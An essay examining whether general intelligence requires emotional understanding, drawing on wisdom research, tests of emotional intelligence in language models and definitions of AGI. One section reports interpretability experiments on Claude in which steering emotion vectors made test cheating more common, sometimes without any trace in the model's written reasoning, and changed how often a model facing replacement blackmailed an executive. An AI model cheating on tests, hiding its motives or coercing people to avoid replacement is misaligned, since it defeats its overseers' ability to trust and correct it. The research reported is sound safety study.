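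Another result suggests the opposite. Glück and Weststrate describe interviews in which people discussed difficult events in their lives. Raters scored the interviews using four wisdom models, including Ardelt's and the Berlin model. People's scores on Ardelt's questionnaire and the Berlin test correlated at only 0.25, but when raters applied the two models to the same interview, their ratings correlated at 0.72. Perhaps compassion and good judgement do go together when people face real trouble. Raters who liked someone may also have rated them highly on every model.

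Grossmann's measures of wise reasoning are based on how people reason about conflicts between people or groups. Raters look for signs that a person considers other points of view, expects change, seeks compromise and admits uncertainty. Scores on a questionnaire version, in which people report how they reasoned during a recent quarrel, correlate at 0.21 with self-rated skill at judging others' emotions. The score no longer includes compassion, but it does include considering other people's perspectives, so some cognitive empathy is built into the measure.

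In reply to the common model, Lees and Young argue in *A Theory of Wisdom Needs Theory of Mind* (2020) that an account of wisdom must include the ability to work out what others think. A manager who carefully considers how staff will feel about a pay cut, but wrongly decides they won't mind, has taken their perspective and is still about to make a foolish decision.

### Why people give better advice than they follow

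In the Bible, people travelled to hear King Solomon's advice, but poor decisions in his own life contributed to his kingdom's downfall. In *Exploring Solomon's Paradox*, Grossmann and Kross (2014) tested whether ordinary people also reason more wisely about other people's problems than their own. They asked 104 students, all in relationships, to imagine that either their own partner or their best friend's partner had been unfaithful. The students then rated how much they wanted more information, sought a compromise and considered everyone's perspective, and listed ways things might turn out. Those who thought about a friend's relationship scored more than one standard deviation higher, a very large difference.

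In a second experiment, 120 students considered the same situations. Some thought in terms of "I" and "me", even when imagining themselves as the friend, while others used names and "he" or "she", even for themselves. Students who thought about their own trouble in the third person reasoned about as wisely as those who thought about a friend's. A third experiment, with 469 adults and a story about betrayal, had broadly similar results, but distance from one's own problem explained only about 1.5 percent of the variation in scores. People aged 60 to 80 did no better than those aged 20 to 40.

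The experiments are good evidence that people reason less wisely about their own troubles, but weak evidence that sharing a friend's feelings has the same effect. They therefore give little support to the idea that wise people understand feelings without sharing them. In the second and third experiments, everyone had to work out why someone felt as they did, so taking a distance did not mean ignoring emotion. A better test of shared feeling is how people reasoned about a friend when they put themselves in the friend's place and thought "I". They reasoned no less wisely in the second experiment and slightly less wisely in the third, where the difference was significant only among the younger adults.

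They also assume that compromise is wise. A student who would leave an unfaithful partner without wanting to hear more would score badly but might be making the right decision.

### Bloom's case against empathy

The psychologist Paul Bloom argues more directly against shared feeling, or affective empathy, in *Against Empathy* (2016). He compares it to a spotlight because it focuses on a few people and neglects everyone else. He does not object to understanding people or wanting to help them.

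One of his examples is a 1995 experiment by Daniel Batson and colleagues. People heard an interview with Sheri, a ten-year-old with a fatal illness who was waiting for treatment to make her more comfortable. They could move her up the waiting list, ahead of children with a stronger claim. About three-quarters of the people told to imagine her feelings moved her up, compared with a third of those told to stay objective.

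We also tend to empathise more with people who are close to us. Grit Hein and colleagues (2010) found that football fans' brains responded more strongly to the pain of a fellow supporter than to that of a rival. Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic (2007) found that people gave an average of $2.38 to help a named girl but only $1.14 after reading statistics about millions of hungry people. However, a 2016 meta-analysis by Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley found that this well-known "identifiable victim effect" is weak on average, with a correlation of just 0.05.

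If Bloom is right, affective empathy can interfere with balancing interests, which Sternberg considers essential to wisdom. The experiment with Sheri is his best evidence because changing how people thought about her changed whether they treated the other children fairly.

The psychologist Jamil Zaki replies that these biases are not a fixed part of empathy. In *Empathy: A Motivated Account* (2014), he argues that people often choose whether to empathise, and avoid it when it would be painful or expensive. Daryl Cameron and Keith Payne (2011) found evidence for this in an experiment where people felt less compassion for eight suffering children than for one, but only if they expected to be asked to help. Karina Schumann, Zaki and Carol Dweck (2014) also found that people who thought of empathy as a skill they could develop were willing to spend longer listening to someone of another race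 describe a painful experience.

Zaki argues persuasively that people can extend their empathy to those they would otherwise ignore. But they first have to notice whom they are ignoring, and feeling Sheri's distress doesn't make anyone aware of the other children on the list. Even on Zaki's account, people need something other than shared feeling to decide where their empathy should go.

Defenders of empathy can also argue that without it people wouldn't care enough to help anyone. Bloom's alternative is compassion, meaning concern for people without sharing their pain. Olga Klimecki, Tania Singer and colleagues (2014) found that people who practised sharing others' suffering felt worse when they watched films of it, and that training in compassion reversed this. Similarly, in *The Wisdom Acquired During Emergencies Scale*, scores on a wisdom questionnaire correlated at 0.40 with concern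 for others but at −0.08 with becoming distressed in emergencies. However, nearly everyone in this research could share other people's feelings, and may have learned compassion partly by doing so as a child. Bloom has good evidence that too much affective empathy can impair judgement, but not that people could judge well without any.

### Is wisdom part of general intelligence?

Glück and Weststrate suspect that people need a certain amount of intelligence to be wise, but that any more makes little difference. Dong and colleagues likewise expected only a small positive correlation between intelligence and wisdom, and many of the earlier studies they discuss found no significant correlation.

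In the Austrian study, the 47 people whose acquaintances had nominated them as wise scored about half a standard deviation higher on vocabulary than the other participants, but practically the same on abstract patterns. The nominees were also better educated, and people may mistake eloquence for wisdom. In *A Route to Well-Being* (2013), Grossmann and colleagues found that Americans who reasoned more wisely about conflicts were more satisfied with their lives and had better relationships, while intelligence was not associated with either.

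The experiments on self-distance also suggest that wise reasoning depends on more than intelligence. The students who thought about their own partners were chosen at random, so the groups should have been about equally intelligent, yet their scores for wise reasoning differed greatly.

These results separate wisdom from IQ, but not necessarily from general intelligence, meaning breadth across tasks. An agent that always makes family quarrels worse lacks an ability, which is one reason some definitions of superintelligence mention wisdom. Unlike general intelligence, however, wisdom also depends on what the agent aims for. An adviser who understands everyone's interests perfectly and exploits them for profit is intelligent, but isn't wise by Sternberg's definition.

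### Proposals for wise machines

In *Imagining and building wise machines*, Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2024), including Grossmann, mainly emphasize metacognition. They treat wisdom as a way of handling problems that nobody can solve by calculation, for example because values conflict or because no one can list the possible outcomes. People approach such problems with rules of thumb and stories about what might happen. They then use metacognition to find out what information is missing, choose between strategies that conflict, and check that the result makes sense.

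In one of their examples, a world-class cardiologist consults a much more junior colleague who knows more about a patient's history. "Trust your own judgement" and "trust people who know more" are both sensible rules, and the cardiologist is wise because she recognises which one applies.

Johnson and colleagues suggest building something similar into AI systems. A system could stop and reconsider, or ask for an outside check, whenever its confidence fell below a set level. Developers could train it first to recognise situations that call for humility and then to act accordingly. To test it, they could give it unfamiliar dilemmas and score its reasoning as well as its answers.

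Emotion has a small part in this proposal. Guilt and shame help people cooperate, because someone who would feel terrible about breaking a promise is easier to trust. The risk of punishment or a bad reputation can also keep people to their promises, and machines might rely on those risks instead. An agent could understand others by imagining being in their place or by reasoning from a theory of how people behave, and reasoning from a theory doesn't require it to feel anything.

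Knowing the limits of one's knowledge is useful for bad purposes too, since a fraudster who checks every assumption is harder to catch. Johnson and colleagues suggest that "perhaps" wise machines would care more about the common good, as people with wise metacognition tend to, but a correlation among humans is a poor guide to machines. They also propose biasing machines towards doing nothing when an action might be harmful by any of several conflicting human standards. This safeguard doesn't depend on compassion, but to apply it a machine would have to know what people count as harm, including humiliation and grief, and that takes emotional understanding.

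## What do present AI systems show?

Language models already have much of the emotional understanding that a wise machine would need. They do better than most people on standard tests of emotional intelligence, though they do less well when an emotion is hidden or easy to confuse with a similar one. It is less clear what this understanding contributes to their other abilities, because they learned both from human writing.

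### Tests of emotional intelligence

Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave five emotional intelligence tests to six models, including ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3. In one question, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker has to choose whether Alfonso is most likely to feel joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. Other questions are about how to respond to a crying colleague, or what to think when a boss is ungrateful. The models averaged 81 percent, while people averaged 56 percent in the original validation studies.

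| Test | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the most effective action in an upsetting situation | 78% | 52% |
| Naming the emotion a situation would cause | 78% | 60% |
| Naming two emotions in a longer story | 85% | 67% |
| Regulating one's own emotions at work | 86% | 56% |
| Managing other people's emotions at work | 75% | 45% |

Some of the questions may have been in the models' training data, since the full lists for the first three tests are online. But the models outscored people by 30 points on the copyrighted questions about regulating one's own emotions, a wider margin than on any of the three public tests. This is only weak evidence against memorisation, because copyrighted questions can leak too.

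Schlegel and colleagues also had ChatGPT-4 write new questions, and raters confirmed that it had not just paraphrased the old ones. When 467 people took both versions, they averaged 62 percent on the originals and 63 percent on the new questions. But average scores rose from 69 to 93 percent on the test about effective actions and fell from 68 to 47 percent on the test about pairs of emotions. ChatGPT-4 could evidently invent plausible emotional situations, but it had little control over how hard the questions were.

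A high score on an emotional test may also be weaker evidence of emotional understanding than it seems. *On the Construct Validity of Performance-Based Emotion Recognition Tests* reports that people's scores on a group of emotion recognition tests correlated with their vocabulary, general knowledge and the number of fiction authors they knew of, but not with their social and emotional functioning. If the same is true of other emotional tests, they partly measure how much a person has read. This could give language models an advantage, since they learn from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

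### Harder emotions and real conversations

Newer models still outscore people on some broad tests. *NICE* (Qi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) asked five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, to rank possible responses to 137 social situations set in China. The models ranked 75 percent of the sets correctly, compared with 70 percent for 14 educated adults. They did best at using emotional information (96 percent, against 83 percent for people) and worst at communication (43 percent, against 52 percent for people). On a question about how to behave at a first meeting, most people ranked "bowing at 180 degrees" last, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 always ranked it second, and GPT-5.5 explained it as a sign of politeness. The size of the gaps in using emotional information and in communication is uncertain because the test had only 12 questions on each.

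Models do worse when they have to tell similar emotions apart. *Chiaroscuro for Emotions* (Bommana, Saim and Jiang, 2026) presents a test of 1,000 new scenes in which the same event pleases one person and upsets another. In one scene, a door jams. The daughter inside the room knows it will stay shut, while her mother in the hallway thinks someone is breaking in. The scenes contain no emotion words. The best of seven models, GPT-5.5, scored 67.3 out of 100 on a measure that weights ten emotions equally, while two human annotators scored 93.0.

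This comparison is unfair to the models because the annotators also wrote the answer key, by discussing the scenes they had disagreed on. Before those discussions, they had given the same answer about 86 percent of the time. GPT-5.5 matched the final key about 68 percent of the time, so a fairer estimate of the gap is 18 points, not 26. Its mistakes were also fairly mild. The answer options already revealed which person was pleased, and most of the errors confused one pleasant emotion with another. GPT-5.5 recognised 88 percent of cases of fear but only 20 percent of cases of joy, most of which it called relief. The annotators also found joy the hardest to agree on.

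*PerSo* (2026) found a smaller gap in real-world persuasion. Models had more trouble inferring emotions than beliefs or intentions. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored six points below the best human participant on emotion, but most people would also score below that participant.

Recognising an emotion is also different from responding to it well. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, tested nine models from 2025 on questions with correct answers and in open conversation. GPT-5 came second on the questions in both English and Chinese, but eighth in English conversation and last in Chinese conversation. Kimi K2 did worse than GPT-5 on the questions but came first in English conversation. In one scenario, a woman makes a candlelit anniversary dinner, and her husband comes home late without a gift, although he had remembered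 the birthday of a colleague's wife. Doubao pointed out that contrast and acknowledged how much it must have hurt. GPT-5 briefly sympathised and then offered several communication techniques.

These ratings partly reflect taste, since some people would find the menu more useful. Still, the result resembles the gap between ability and habit in psychopathy. All nine models also did worse on hidden emotions than on obvious ones, and none identified more than 38 percent of the hidden ones in English. Psychiatric Times' *How Can We Make Supersmart Chatbots More Emotionally Intelligent?* (2026) similarly criticizes chatbots for often missing emotional cues from vulnerable people in real conversations.

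### Working out what people believe

Understanding emotions often requires knowing what someone believes, as with the mother outside the jammed door. Psychologists test this with false-belief stories, in which a character puts something away and leaves the room, someone else moves it, and the test-taker has to predict where the character will look. A 2024 study by James Strachan and colleagues, described in *Can large language models reproduce humans’ perspective-dependent judgements of gratitude?*, compared three models with 1,907 people on this and related skills. GPT-4 matched people on false beliefs and did at least as well on irony and hints, but did worse on faux pas, which are remarks that hurt someone by accident. The researchers attributed this weakness mostly to caution, because GPT-4 could tell that a remark was hurtful but would not say whether the speaker had known what made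 it hurtful.

*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) recounts a well-known objection. In one standard story, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and wrongly believes it contains chocolate. In 2023 Tomer Ullman changed such stories slightly, for example by making the bag transparent, and GPT-3.5 often failed to notice that the character would no longer be fooled. A model that had only learned how these stories usually go would make this mistake. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) adds that GPT-4o did barely better than chance on stories from ExploreToM, a program that searches for difficult cases. Both results concern old models, and a search for difficult cases will find some, but the results are still good reasons not to rely on the standard stories.

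Researchers can also examine how a model gets the answer. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) found that one set of components in the model Qwen2.5-14B tracks whether a representation differs from the present state of the world, and another set retrieves the answer. The first set is not specific to minds, since it also helps when the representation is an out-of-date photograph. In people, by contrast, Rebecca Saxe and Nancy Kanwisher (2003) found brain regions that respond more to stories about false beliefs than to stories about false photographs. Sahin and colleagues leave open whether the model also has components specific to beliefs. If it doesn't, it uses general mechanisms for a task that people do partly with specialised ones.

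### Emotion representations in Claude

None of these tests shows whether anything like an emotion influences what a model does. Sofroniew and colleagues investigated this in Claude Sonnet 4.5. A language model turns each piece of text into long lists of numbers, its internal activity, and researchers can look for patterns in them that correspond to a concept. The Anthropic team did so in four steps:

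1. They chose 171 words for emotions and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each, in which a character felt that emotion.
2. They ran the stories back through the model and averaged its internal activity for each emotion.
3. They subtracted the average across all the emotions, which left what was distinctive about each one.
4. They removed patterns that were also prominent in emotionally neutral text.

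This gave them 171 "emotion vectors". To check that the vectors responded to more than emotional words, the researchers wrote messages in which a user had taken Tylenol for back pain, and varied only the dose. As the dose became dangerous, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active.

The team then asked the model to choose between pairs of 64 activities and turned its choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, formatting data 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. The "blissful" vector tended to be more active for activities the model preferred (*r* = 0.71), and the "hostile" vector for those it avoided (*r* = −0.74).

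A correlation like this could arise even if the vectors had no effect on the choice. The researchers therefore used a technique called steering, strengthening one vector at a time while the model read half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that the model had chosen half the time would be chosen about 77 percent of the time after a gain of 212 points, and about 15 percent after a loss of 303. Across the 35 vectors tested, those that had correlated more strongly with the model's preferences also tended to change them more when strengthened (*r* = 0.85).

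This is strong evidence that the representations influence choice. It is weaker evidence of anything like a mood, because the researchers steered the model while it read about the activity, which may have made the activity itself seem more pleasant, much as adding the word "delightful" would.

Other experiments come closer to human emotion. When Sofroniew and colleagues gave the model programming tasks that it could not complete honestly, the "desperate" vector became more active with each failure and peaked when the model considered cheating. Strengthening that vector made cheating more common, sometimes without any sign of emotion in the model's written reasoning. Strengthening "calm" made cheating less common. In another test, an early version of the model learned that a company was about to replace it and that the executive in charge was having an affair. Moderately strengthening "anger"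 made blackmail more likely, but at extreme strength the model told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage. Weakening "nervous" also made blackmail more likely, as if it had removed a restraint. Damasio would expect something similar from people who lose the feeling that a choice is dangerous.

The vectors are also relevant to affective empathy. When users described a loss or a threat, the "sad" or "afraid" vector became more active, and so did the "loving" vector. But the same vectors represent the emotions of the user, story characters and the assistant, so an active "sad" vector doesn't show whether the model shares the user's sadness or only recognises it.

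### Are these functional emotions?

In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) argue that the study does not show that the model has functional emotions. On their account, emotions must interpret situations flexibly and then reorganise how the mind works, but they need not involve a body or conscious feeling. Fear, for example, narrows attention, speeds up decisions, affects what people remember and motivates them to escape, and these changes last for a while. Goldenberg and Gross accept that the model's representations change its output, but note that everything else in a conversation does too. The study did not show that the representations narrow attention or produce a lasting change in motivation.

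They also point out that brain scans have not found a consistent pattern of activity for each human emotion, so a consistent "afraid" vector looks more like knowledge of the concept of fear than like fear. The suspicion is reasonable, but the method would have produced one vector per emotion anyway, because averaging 1,200 stories gives a single pattern even if the individual cases vary widely.

Goldenberg and Gross are right about what the study measured. They are less convincing when they argue from the model's design, in which each piece of text goes through a fixed sequence of calculations. A model that reasons in writing can repeat that sequence a few times or many, and what it has already written affects what it does next. The blackmail figures they quote also suggest more than a change of wording. Strengthening "desperate" while suppressing "calm" raised the blackmail rate from 22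 to 72 percent, and the reverse lowered it to zero. It would be fairly easy to test whether strengthening "desperate" also makes the model consider fewer options, decide sooner or ignore information unrelated to the threat. If it did, and the effects outlasted the event that caused them, the model would meet most of Goldenberg and Gross's standard.

In The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about ‘emotions’?*, the neuroscientist Nicole Rust takes the study as a sign that something like emotion can exist without feeling and can help to solve problems. As an example of a benefit, she cites a session in which the "desperate" vector became active as the model used up its computing budget, and the model decided to work more efficiently. Without an experiment, though, we can't tell whether the vector's activity caused that decision or only coincided with it. The evidence that these states can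 cause harm is stronger than the evidence that they help.

### Does emotion improve a model's work?

In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) put short emotional sentences, such as "I'm seriously freaking out about this decision!", before questions from six standard tests. Accuracy barely changed. On school mathematics problems, DeepSeek got 95.0 percent right without an emotional sentence and 94.6 to 95.4 percent with one, depending on the emotion. Results varied more on questions about social situations, but none of the emotions helped consistently.

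Zhao and colleagues then trained a small program to pick the most helpful of six emotions for each question, which brought modest gains. The gains may have little to do with emotion, because a program choosing among six emotionless sentences might also find some that happened to help. The emotional sentences also expressed the user's feelings, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if the model's own state changed.

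Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, directly changed the internal state of a small model, Qwen3-8B, to vary how positive, excited and in control it was. Moderate settings usually worked best. Mild excitement improved results on reasoning, programming and mathematics by 4.7 percent, and mild positivity improved the creativity of its stories, as rated by another language model, by 6.5 percent. However, a slightly negative state made unsafe answers much less common.

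Extreme settings could harm performance because any strong interference damages a model. Sun and colleagues partly ruled this out by altering randomly chosen features, which had much smaller effects. The gains are harder to trust because they come from picking the best of many settings after seeing the results. Even if the gains are real, they resemble the modest effect of a good mood on human creativity, and the model could do the tasks without any alteration. However, the emotion representations were still present in the neutral state, so, as in the experiments on human mood, it was not an absence of emotion.

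### New mathematics and convincing fiction

In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow and one of the most famous problems in mathematics. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. They proved that a smooth outside force can make the equations "blow up", producing infinite speeds. In November, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture closely tied to how prime numbers are distributed.

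These results meet the standard definition of creativity, because a proof of a famous open problem is both original and effective. How much of that creativity came from the systems themselves is less certain. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. The results also count against Poincaré's view that creating new mathematics requires a felt sense of beauty, unless the systems have one. However, mathematicians with that sense wrote much of what the systems learned from, so the systems may be relying on it indirectly.

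Fiction and poetry depend more on knowing what moves people. Brian Porter and Edouard Machery (2024) showed 1,634 people poems by well-known poets and imitations by ChatGPT-3.5. The participants correctly identified whether a poem was by a human or AI 46.6 percent of the time, slightly worse than guessing. In a second experiment, people generally rated the AI poems more highly. Most of the readers knew little about poetry, and Porter and Machery think they preferred the AI poems because these were easier to understand.

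Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon (2025) asked AI models and writers with graduate training to imitate award-winning authors in passages of up to 450 words. Expert readers, who did not know who had written what, strongly preferred the human passages when the models had only instructions and examples. After the researchers trained ChatGPT on an author's complete works, the experts preferred the AI passages for both style and quality.

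A model can therefore write prose that experts admire, at least over a page or so. But the task rewarded imitation, and the extra training made the model a better mimic, not necessarily more original. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024) found that writers who could use AI-generated ideas wrote stories that readers considered more creative, but the stories were more like one another. Models have improved much since these experiments, so the scores matter less than the design. To test originality, judges would have to compare whole bodies of work, because a model that writes the same excellent story a hundred times would pass any test that judges stories one at a time.

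Present AI systems show that a writer can affect readers without having lived through what it describes. This holds whether or not a maker must care about the work to count as creative. But the systems don't show that a writer can affect readers without emotional understanding, because the models learned what grief sounds like from people who had grieved.

### AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero, an older system that David Silver and colleagues described in full in 2018, avoids this problem because it learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi without studying human games. Its designers gave it the rules, and it began by playing random moves against itself. It used the results to train a network that estimated which moves were promising and who was likely to win. After about four hours of training, it played chess better than Stockfish, then one of the strongest programs. In a 1,000-game match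 against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest.

AlphaZero also played differently, readily giving up pieces for advantages that appeared only many moves later, as the chess writers Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan describe in *Game Changer* (2019). Lisa Schut and colleagues (2025) extracted ideas from AlphaZero that were absent from human games and taught them to four grandmasters, who then solved related positions better. This suggests that AlphaZero did more than recombine what experts already knew.

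AlphaZero had no information about people and no concept of an opponent who could be upset by losing. Its play was still original and extremely effective, so originality in a narrow field does not require emotional understanding or affective empathy. It had a value function, but a chess score is too specialised to count as an emotion by Adolphs's list. Hardly anyone thinks AlphaZero felt anything, although no test could prove that it didn't.

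Those who think emotional understanding is necessary can fairly reply that people invented chess and chose AlphaZero's goal, which made its task much easier than deciding what is worth creating. AlphaZero is still a counterexample to the claim that all original work needs emotional understanding, but a novel or a peace treaty, unlike a chess game, has no fixed rules for determining success.

### Removing emotion from a language model

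Language models have the breadth that AlphaZero lacked, but they also understand emotion, so they can't show that breadth is possible without emotional understanding. They don't show that it is necessary either, because their developers trained them on human writing, which is full of emotion, and they would have learned about emotion whether or not it helped them with anything else. They also leave the role of felt emotion open, since nobody knows whether they feel anything. If they feel nothing, much of what people have credited to feeling can happen without it, but if they do feel, their abilities are no evidence against its importance.

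Researchers could answer part of the question by removing the emotion vectors from a capable model while it works and measuring what it can no longer do. If *h* is the model's internal activity and *v* is an emotion vector of length one, then *h* − (*h*·*v*)*v* is the same activity with that emotion removed. For example, if *h* = (3, 4) and *v* = (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). Because the 171 vectors overlap, researchers would have to remove every direction that can be formed by combining them.

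The researchers would then test the model on emotional understanding, mathematics, programming and long-term planning, and have it write stories for judges who don't know which version of the model wrote them. For comparison, they would remove the same number of vectors for other concepts, such as tools or weather, since removing any vectors might do some damage.

| Result | Most likely explanation |
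|---|---|
| Only emotional tests and stories get worse | The model uses these representations to understand people, but not for reasoning in general |
| Mathematics and planning also get worse, and by more than in the comparison | This model relies on them for general reasoning, though another design might not |
| Nothing gets worse | The model stores the same information elsewhere, so the removal failed |

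The second result would be the hardest to interpret. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the "desperate" vector also makes the model more likely to write "urgent" and "bankrupt". A model without the vector might plan badly because it had lost knowledge about deadlines rather than emotion. The experiment would also share the main weakness of the brain-damage studies, since its result might not apply to systems with other designs.

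Training a new model without emotional material would avoid that weakness. Its developers could use mathematics, computer code and technical manuals, then check that the model couldn't predict what people feel. If it could still learn unfamiliar kinds of task about as well as a model trained on the same amount of ordinary text, that would be strong evidence that broad ability doesn't require emotional understanding. If it couldn't, the reason would be unclear, because a filter that removed every angry letter and every description of a worried patient would also remove much of what a model could learn about history, law and medicine.

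## Could a mind without emotion count as generally intelligent?

Suppose a model trained only on mathematics, code and technical manuals learned to solve new kinds of engineering and planning problems as quickly as any person, but couldn't tell why a widow might cry at a funeral. Researchers could agree about everything this model can do and still disagree about whether it is generally intelligent, because the main definitions differ in how much weight they give to understanding people and in whether one serious weakness disqualifies a system.

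### Success across all environments

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a definition that would apply to humans, dogs, flies and machines alike. They reduced experts' definitions of human intelligence to an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and then turned this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

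- π is the agent, meaning any rule that chooses the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, such as a game, a maze or a job. It responds to each action with an observation and a reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
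- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit halves it, so simple environments count for more.
- Υ(π) is the agent's universal intelligence.

Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence scores an agent by the reward it earns. This reward is only a number, and the agent doesn't have to enjoy it. Some people objected that the definition leaves out emotion. Legg and Hutter reply that emotion is relevant only if it measurably affects performance, which they think it might. Emotions that improved an agent's performance would raise its score, but an agent without emotions would get the same score if it performed equally well.

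AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, has the highest possible score. It considers every environment that fits its experience so far, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Its definition includes no moods or interrupts. No computer could carry out the calculation, so AIXI can't be built and doesn't show that a real agent could manage without emotion.

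The formula also doesn't measure speed, which is supposed to be emotion's main advantage. The agent and the environment take turns, so Simon's kitchen fire would not spread while the agent decided what to do. Legg and Hutter write that they do not care whether an agent is clever or "absurdly inefficient", as long as it succeeds.

Understanding people helps an agent only in environments that contain people, and these may have very little weight. Suppose there were just two environments, a game that takes 3 bits to describe and a dinner party that takes 10. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/1,024. An agent that collects 0.9 in the game and nothing at the party scores 0.9/8, or about 0.113. A second agent that collects 0.8 in the game and the full reward of 1 at the party scores 0.8/8 + 1/1,024, or about 0.101. The first agent counts as more intelligent even though it fails at the party. A real dinner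 party would presumably take far more than 10 bits to describe, so its weight would be even smaller.

This result depends on the weights, which are open to challenge. Legg and Hutter justify them by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes their wide range of environments but rejects this justification. The weights also depend on which idealised computer runs the programs. Legg and Hutter expected the choice to make little difference, but Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that it can make an enormous one. If the computer had a built-in instruction for simulating a dinner party, that environment would take only a few bits to describe, and social skill would count for a great deal.

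Nobody can settle whether a mind without emotion is generally intelligent by calculating a score, either. Legg and Veness (2011) explain in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that the universal intelligence measure is only "asymptotically computable", so more computing brings the estimate closer to the true value but may never reach it.

### Emotional intelligence as a part of general intelligence

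Psychologists who study human intelligence often use the Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) model, which puts narrow abilities at the bottom, broad ones such as visual processing in the middle, and the general factor *g* at the top. In *Emotional Intelligence Is A Second-Stratum Factor Of Intelligence*, MacCann, Joseph and colleagues (2014) proposed adding emotional intelligence to the middle level. In *A Conceptual Replication of Emotional Intelligence as a Second-Stratum Factor of Intelligence*, Evans, Hughes and Steptoe-Warren (2019) found further support using different tests and 830 people.

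If emotional intelligence is one of the broad abilities that make up general intelligence, people who are good at it should tend to be good at the others too. *Measuring emotional intelligence with the MSCEIT 2* reports a correlation of around 0.60 between emotional intelligence and other broad abilities, after correcting for measurement error. That correlation is strong, but a person can still be weak in one ability and strong in another. If scores follow a bell curve, about 7 percent of people who are two standard deviations below average in emotional intelligence will be above average in any one other broad ability.

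A person's general score may not reveal a weakness in emotional intelligence. Someone who scored 130 on nine broad abilities and 70 on emotional intelligence would average 124. Most IQ tests don't include emotional questions, so the weakness might not affect the person's IQ. In psychometrics, general intelligence doesn't require a minimum score on any single broad ability, so a Fields medallist who reads faces badly can still count as generally intelligent.

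Critics also doubt that emotional intelligence belongs in the model. *Putting ‘Emotional Intelligences’ in Their Place* names two long-running disputes, over whether emotions are rational processes and whether a question about emotion can have a correct answer. Stankov (2017), in *Overemphasized “g”*, thinks the case for including emotional intelligence is nearly good enough but objects to how the tests are scored. Many tests count an answer as correct if it matches other people's answers, and researchers may know little about those people.

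Stankov also points out that scores calculated this way correlated at 0.42 with agreeableness, a personality trait that includes warmth and cooperation. Ability test scores usually have almost no correlation with personality. The emotional tests may therefore partly measure how nice someone is, in which case a cold person who understood people well would score too low. *How Multidimensional Is Emotional Intelligence?* describes a debate about whether emotional intelligence is one ability or several partly separate ones. If it is several, a person could be good at explaining emotions but bad at calming anyone down.

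More broadly, Stankov argues that psychologists overemphasize *g*. He estimates that it accounts for about 35 percent of the variance in typical sets of mental tests, but only about 24 percent when researchers include tests of the senses. A single score is less informative about any one ability when the tests cover a wider range of abilities.

A machine's abilities don't have to be correlated the way human abilities are. Legg and Hutter note that a collection of programs written for standard IQ questions might score respectably and be almost useless at anything else. So a high score on reasoning tests is much weaker evidence of emotional understanding in a machine than in a person.

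### Two points out of a hundred

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) adapts the CHC model to machines. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and divides this into ten equally weighted domains: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, memory retrieval, vision, hearing and speed.

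Emotional intelligence is not one of the ten. The closest is theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want or feel, which is worth 2 of the 10 points for reasoning. In one sample question, Mary picks up a can of Pringles in a shop. The crisps inside are mouldy, and the system has to say whether she is likely to know. To earn the 2 points, a system must reach human-level accuracy on two published tests, which is 87.5 percent on one and 85.4 percent on the other.

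A system with no theory of mind could therefore score 98 percent. A stricter count includes other tasks that involve emotion. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their commonsense questions cover cognitive empathy, for instance by asking whether people would get angry at someone who hurt children for fun, and that good image captioning requires recognising emotions in faces. The table assumes that a system without emotional understanding would lose all the points for each of these kinds of task.

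| Task the system fails | Points lost | Highest score still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of mind | 2 | 98% |
| Commonsense, which gives no partial credit | 2 | 96% |
| Visual perception, which includes reading faces | 4 | 92% |
| Changing the emotional tone of a sentence, and quickly picking out the angriest voice | 2 | 90% |

Even 90 percent is probably too low, because a system could describe most pictures without reading anyone's face. It could also get full marks for social science without knowing any psychology, since it needs proficiency in only two of the five subjects, which include microeconomics and macroeconomics.

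However, Hendrycks and colleagues reserve the term AGI for a score of 100 percent. By that standard, a system that scores 98 percent is not an AGI, so some emotional understanding is necessary by definition, even though it contributes little to the score.

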